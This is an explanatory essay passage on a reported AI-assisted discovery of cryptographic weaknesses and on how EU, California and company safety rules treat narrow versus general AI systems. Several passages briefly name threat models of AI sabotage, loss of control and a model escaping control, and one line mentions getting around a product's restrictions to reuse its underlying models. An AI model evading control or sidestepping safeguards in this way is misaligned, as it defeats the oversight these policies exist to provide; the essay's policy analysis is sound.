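Someone who finds a fast way to work out secret keys doesn't need a laboratory to use it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electrical grids among the things cryptography protects. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions, so a fast way to reverse one of them could affect an enormous number of people at once.

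On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found these while testing unreleased general models, not with a dedicated solver. They haven't explained how much of the work the models did and how much their researchers did.

| What the companies disclosed | What they did not disclose |
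|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms they affect |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How much computing an attack would take |
| They don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography | The methods used to find them |
| Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 | Exactly when they found them |

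Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that researchers expect to remain hard even for a future quantum computer. The companies say it rests on different mathematics, without the weaknesses they found. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on the new standards that is separate from these findings. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found Anthropic's work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

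A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm may be a good reason to replace the algorithm even if nobody can exploit the weakness yet. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common type of cryptography, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer. At a billion billion steps a second, that is about 11 trillion years. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new method needed only 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Cryptographers would call the algorithm broken, although an attack would still take about 40,000 years. If later improvements reduced the number to 2⁸⁰, an attack would take about two weeks.

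Governments had responded before the companies made their statement. On 2 December, three US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. But one of them, the NSA, which breaks codes and protects secret government communications, also told those who run the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

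The next day, NIST (2026), the agency that sets US civilian standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to speed up the switch to them. Soghoian notes that this assurance seems to be about Anthropic's published research, not the secret findings. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would require a quantum computer.

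Outsiders have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, examined which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Valsorda inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main type, were affected. The *Financial Times* has since reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common version. These accounts don't establish which algorithms are weak, but Valsorda's reasoning shows that people can find clues in even careful official advice.

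The new standards protect only those who adopt them, and adoption will take much longer than installing Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Slammer used, which many people failed to do in six months. Changing algorithms also can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied, because a later attack could still reveal them. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take important systems out of service. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, also reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but advised businesses to move quickly.

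As far as outsiders know, finding these weaknesses required advanced general models, but exploiting one might require much less capability. Once someone finds a practical method for recovering keys, a programmer could write a program that does only that. The program would have no goals or general intelligence, but whoever ran it could read other people's messages or impersonate a bank.

### Why a chess engine is different

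These cases differ from chess in what the output affects, whether it causes harm without a further human step, how long defenders have to respond, and who has access.

| | What the output affects | Human steps before harm | Time to respond | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | A game | None, but the worst result is a lost game | No response needed | Anyone |
| Slammer | Computers with the flaw, and their networks | None after its release | Minutes | Anyone who could copy the worm |
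| Knight's software | Share prices and Knight's money | None after the orders arrived | Less than an hour | One broker |
| Molecule designer | Which poisons people know about | Making and using the substance | Probably months or longer | Its owner, or anyone if it is open source |
| Key-recovery method, if practical | Secrets and identities | Running the program | Perhaps years to change algorithms, but little warning of an attack | So far, apparently two companies and some governments |

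Access matters only if the output can cause harm. Anyone can download a chess engine that beats the world champion, but its moves don't endanger anyone. When the output is hazardous, limiting access can give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted who can see their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, defenders should use that time to replace the weak algorithms rather than count on the findings staying secret.

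A required human step helps only if it gives people a real chance to stop the harm. A chemist needs time and equipment to make each batch of poison and might be caught buying the materials, but an attacker with a program for recovering keys might only have to start it, and could use it against thousands of victims. Automatic defences are better when people are too slow. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that system administrators couldn't respond to such fast worms by hand. A simple trading limit could have stopped Knight's software without anyone diagnosing the fault.

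In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. They argue that people can decide how much power to give a system, and that those who worry about superintelligence often assume instead that power automatically grows with capability. They recommend controls that other industries already use, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong and limits that give each program only the access it needs.

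The cases of harm fit this distinction well. Slammer had almost no capability beyond copying itself, but the flaw gave it power over tens of thousands of computers. Knight's software had modest capability and a direct connection to the stock market. A chess engine has far more impressive abilities than either, but people have given it power only over the pieces on a board.

The distinction is less reassuring for abilities that can be used to gain power. Nobody gave Slammer permission to use the computers it infected. Similarly, a program that can work out a company's secret keys may let its user into systems the company meant to keep closed. Limiting a program's official access is therefore a good defence against accidents like Knight's, but a weaker one against programs that can get access without permission.

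## How do laws and safety frameworks treat narrow systems?

Governments could regulate a dangerous program based on its abilities, its uses, or the systems it is connected to. The European Union's and California's main rules for advanced AI models apply to general-purpose models, so they don't cover a chess engine or a SAT solver, however fast. Leading AI companies organise their own safety policies around particular kinds of harm, so a single dangerous skill can be enough to require safeguards.

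### What counts as general-purpose in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks of their use, and "general-purpose AI models" according to their capabilities. It defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this definition, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

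The definition doesn't tell developers how to measure generality. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if:

- training it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers, and
- it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

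By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 1 billion parameters would reach 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research.

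The European Commission accepts that the amount of computing used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its generality, but developers can estimate that amount fairly easily. The Commission included language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because, in the Commission's view, no other kind of output allows such a wide range of abilities.

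Its examples include several models that do only one thing, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, or ten times the threshold:

| Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Passes the simple test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
| Speech transcriber | Yes | No |
| Music generator that can sing lyrics | Yes | No |
| Chess or video-game player | No | No |
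| Weather model | No | No |

The transcriber passes the simple test because it generates text, but the Commission makes an exception for models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. Because the computing threshold only creates a presumption, a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it can perform an unusually wide range of tasks.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also add models below the threshold. Developers of models in this group must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents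 and protect the models from theft.

A narrow model can't be classed as having systemic risk, because the Act defines that risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Narrow systems may still fall under the Act's rules on particular uses. Software that sorts job applications does only one task, but the European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as high-risk because it can affect somebody's career. These rules aren't yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives start dates of December 2027 for uses like this one and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

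Enforcement is further along for the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

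### Is a SAT solver AI at all?

The Act's rules on uses apply only to AI systems, which by its definition must "infer" how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give an example of software that may fall outside this definition, a chess program that relies on rules its builders wrote and has learned nothing from data. Deep Blue worked in much this way, so it might not count as AI under EU law. AlphaZero would almost certainly qualify because it learned from its own games.

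SAT solvers are harder to classify. The guidelines list deductive engines and search methods among the techniques of AI, and a modern solver searches and deduces new clauses. But the guidelines exclude software that only improves the performance of well-established optimisation methods, and the Act isn't meant to cover programs that just carry out rules written by people. The European Commission says nobody could draw up a complete list of the systems the Act covers and excludes.

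Lawyers and campaigners have criticised this vagueness. Linklaters' *EU* treats AlphaFold as clearly AI and the arcade game Frogger as clearly ordinary software, but finds no sharp boundary between the two categories. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fits the Act's definition even though the Commission excludes it.

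For most solvers the answer makes little practical difference, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. It could matter for a solver that helps control railway signals, since safety components of transport networks are among the high-risk uses.

### California's foundation models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models". These are foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, a foundation model has to meet three conditions:

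1. Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
2. Its developer designed it for generality of output.
3. People can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

A chess network would meet none of California's three conditions, even if its training took 10²⁷ operations. A model trained only on mathematics that turned out to be good at many other things would be harder to classify. It might fail California's first two conditions, which concern the data and the design, but meet the EU's definition, which concerns what the model can do.

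The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law itself, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), acknowledges that smaller companies' foundation models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that another law might then be needed.

SB 53 requires developers of the models it covers to consider catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A company that sold a narrow program for designing nerve agents would have no duties under SB 53, although helping to create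 chemical weapons is one of the harms the law is meant to prevent.

### Company policies based on kinds of harm

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The details differ, but the basic procedure is similar:

1. Choose kinds of harm that could be extremely serious.
2. For each one, describe an ability that would make the harm much more likely.
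3. Test whether a new model has that ability or is close to it.
4. If it does, or if the tests can't rule it out, add safeguards before releasing it.

| Company | Version | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
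| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is an example of the second step. A model reaches it, regardless of its other abilities, if it would give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

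In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that could operate a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry but not in cybersecurity or self-improvement. It had no definite evidence that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, but added safeguards as a precaution. Two months earlier, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a similar threshold.

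Some of the thresholds are hard to reach without broad ability. A system that automates AI research, for example, has to choose experiments, write code and interpret results. The companies also wrote these policies for their own most advanced models, which are general. If a small firm builds a system that designs hazardous molecules, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies don't apply to it.

### Four systems under both tests

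Suppose a regulator had to assess four systems, first with an EU-style test of generality and then with a harm-based test that covers every system, not only the most advanced models. The first is a standard SAT solver that anyone can download. The second is a chess engine that uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. The third is a molecule designer that learned from chemical data and can search for toxic molecules. The fourth is a language model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its developer has connected it to the SAT solver so that it can write formulas and use the solver's answers.

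| System | Test of generality | Test of harm |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solver | Not general-purpose | No safeguards needed |
| Chess engine | Not general-purpose | No safeguards needed |
| Molecule designer | Not general-purpose | May need safeguards against chemical weapons |
| Language model with solver | General-purpose, with presumed systemic risk | Depends on what the two can do together |

The tests give matching results for the chess engine, whose output affects only a game. Their results also match for the SAT solver, but for different reasons. Security researchers use such solvers to find flaws in software, so the solver has some connection to cyberattacks, but it passes the test of harm because attackers can already get the same help for free. If a new solver could recover the keys that protect bank accounts, the test of harm would require safeguards immediately.

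The new solver would probably get the same result as the old one under the EU-style test, since both take a formula and return an assignment. A regulator who wanted to include it could argue that many kinds of problems can be translated into SAT, but the solver's owner could reply that the generality comes from whoever writes the translations.

The tests differ most clearly on the molecule designer. It isn't general-purpose, however toxic its suggestions are, because it does one kind of work and doesn't generate language, images or video. Under the test of harm, the regulator would have to find out how much the program helps someone who still has to make and deliver the poison. It might help a beginner very little and a state laboratory a lot.

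The language model is general-purpose with or without the solver. Connecting the two takes no extra training, and the Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as responsible for a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. (California would not cover the model at all, because 5 × 10²⁵ is below its threshold.)

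The solver could make more difference to the test of harm. The model might understand a program well enough to turn a question about its security into a formula, but be unable to solve it. The solver might be able to solve the formula but not to write it. Together they might find flaws that neither could find alone, so the regulator would have to test them together.

The disagreement over the molecule designer could be reversed for a small language model. If training the model took 2 × 10²³ operations and it could write emails, summarise articles and answer simple questions, it would probably count as general-purpose under EU law, even if it had no dangerous skill. Its developer would have to document how it was built and publish a summary of its training data, among other things, but would not have the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

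### Proposals to allow narrow AI and restrict general AI

Some people want to go much further than current law and stop the development of the most general systems, while keeping the benefits of narrow ones.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes one such proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, because such systems could replace people instead of helping them. The rules would become stricter as a system combined more of these qualities:

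| Strong in | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety plan | Much stronger proof of safety and control |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aguirre would also ban any system of the last kind that took more than 10²⁷ operations to train or ran at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the limit.

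A protein predictor is highly intelligent within its field but has little autonomy or generality, so Aguirre's scheme would allow it with few restrictions. A language model that answers questions has both intelligence and generality. If its developer lets it run programs and work for days without supervision, it may have autonomy as well. The scheme therefore depends on companies resisting the commercial pressure to turn tools into agents.

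A November 2025 draft international agreement from researchers at MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research into getting more ability from the same amount of computing. The body in charge could allow exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Under this draft, the developer of a chess network that took 10²⁵ operations to train would need an exemption, whereas the EU would leave the same network alone. The draft is stricter here because MIRI's researchers want to prevent superintelligence and think a mistake could be fatal, so they require the developer to show that a large training run is safe.

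In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI proposes a goal for companies rather than a law. He argues for systems that far outperform people at particular problems, such as diagnosing diseases, without unlimited autonomy. Earlier that year, Microsoft researchers had reported that a diagnostic system solved up to about 85% of 304 difficult medical cases, while a group of experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage.

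Microsoft built this narrow product out of general language models, which played different roles in a simulated panel of doctors. Anyone who got around the product's restrictions might be able to use the underlying models for something else, and the EU would still regulate those models as general-purpose.

### Why generality is a difficult place to draw the line

The most obvious objection to all these rules is that narrow systems can be hazardous too, as molecule designers and methods for breaking encryption show. A rule that exempted narrow AI would leave these hazards to other laws, such as those on chemical weapons and computer crime. The objection applies less to Aguirre's scheme, which can require a safety case for a system with only one strong quality. MIRI's exemptions could also exclude dangerous fields, but many useful biological models need far less computing than MIRI's limits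 allow, so they would not need an exemption.

There is also no agreed measure of generality. The EU's exceptions depend on "significant generality", which remains undefined, as Technology's Legal Edge notes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes testing models directly in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

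The result depends on how the tester combines the scores. Suppose a model gets 9 out of 10 in three areas and 1 in the other, and needs an overall score of 6 to count as general. Burden and colleagues considered three kinds of average, which would give:

| Average | How it works | Score | General? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add the four scores and divide by 4 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Geometric | Multiply the four scores and take the fourth root | 5.2 | No |
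| Harmonic | Divide 4 by the sum of 1/score | 3.0 | No |

The last two averages penalise a serious weakness more heavily. That seems right if generality means having no large gaps, but it gives developers an easy way to avoid regulation. A company could leave its model weak in one area, sell it for work in the other three, and let customers add the missing ability with another program. Burden and colleagues recommended no particular average or pass mark, and warned that the components around a model can change how general it is.

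Inspectors would also struggle to tell a weather model from a language model before training had finished. They could estimate the amount of computing from the number of chips and how long they had been running, but that wouldn't show which kind of model was being trained. For that, they would need to see the training data or the code, which companies and governments may want to keep secret. Even then, a model's abilities can be hard to predict until somebody tests it. These difficulties are a strong practical reason for using computing thresholds, even though the thresholds miss dangerous small models and sometimes catch harmless narrow ones.
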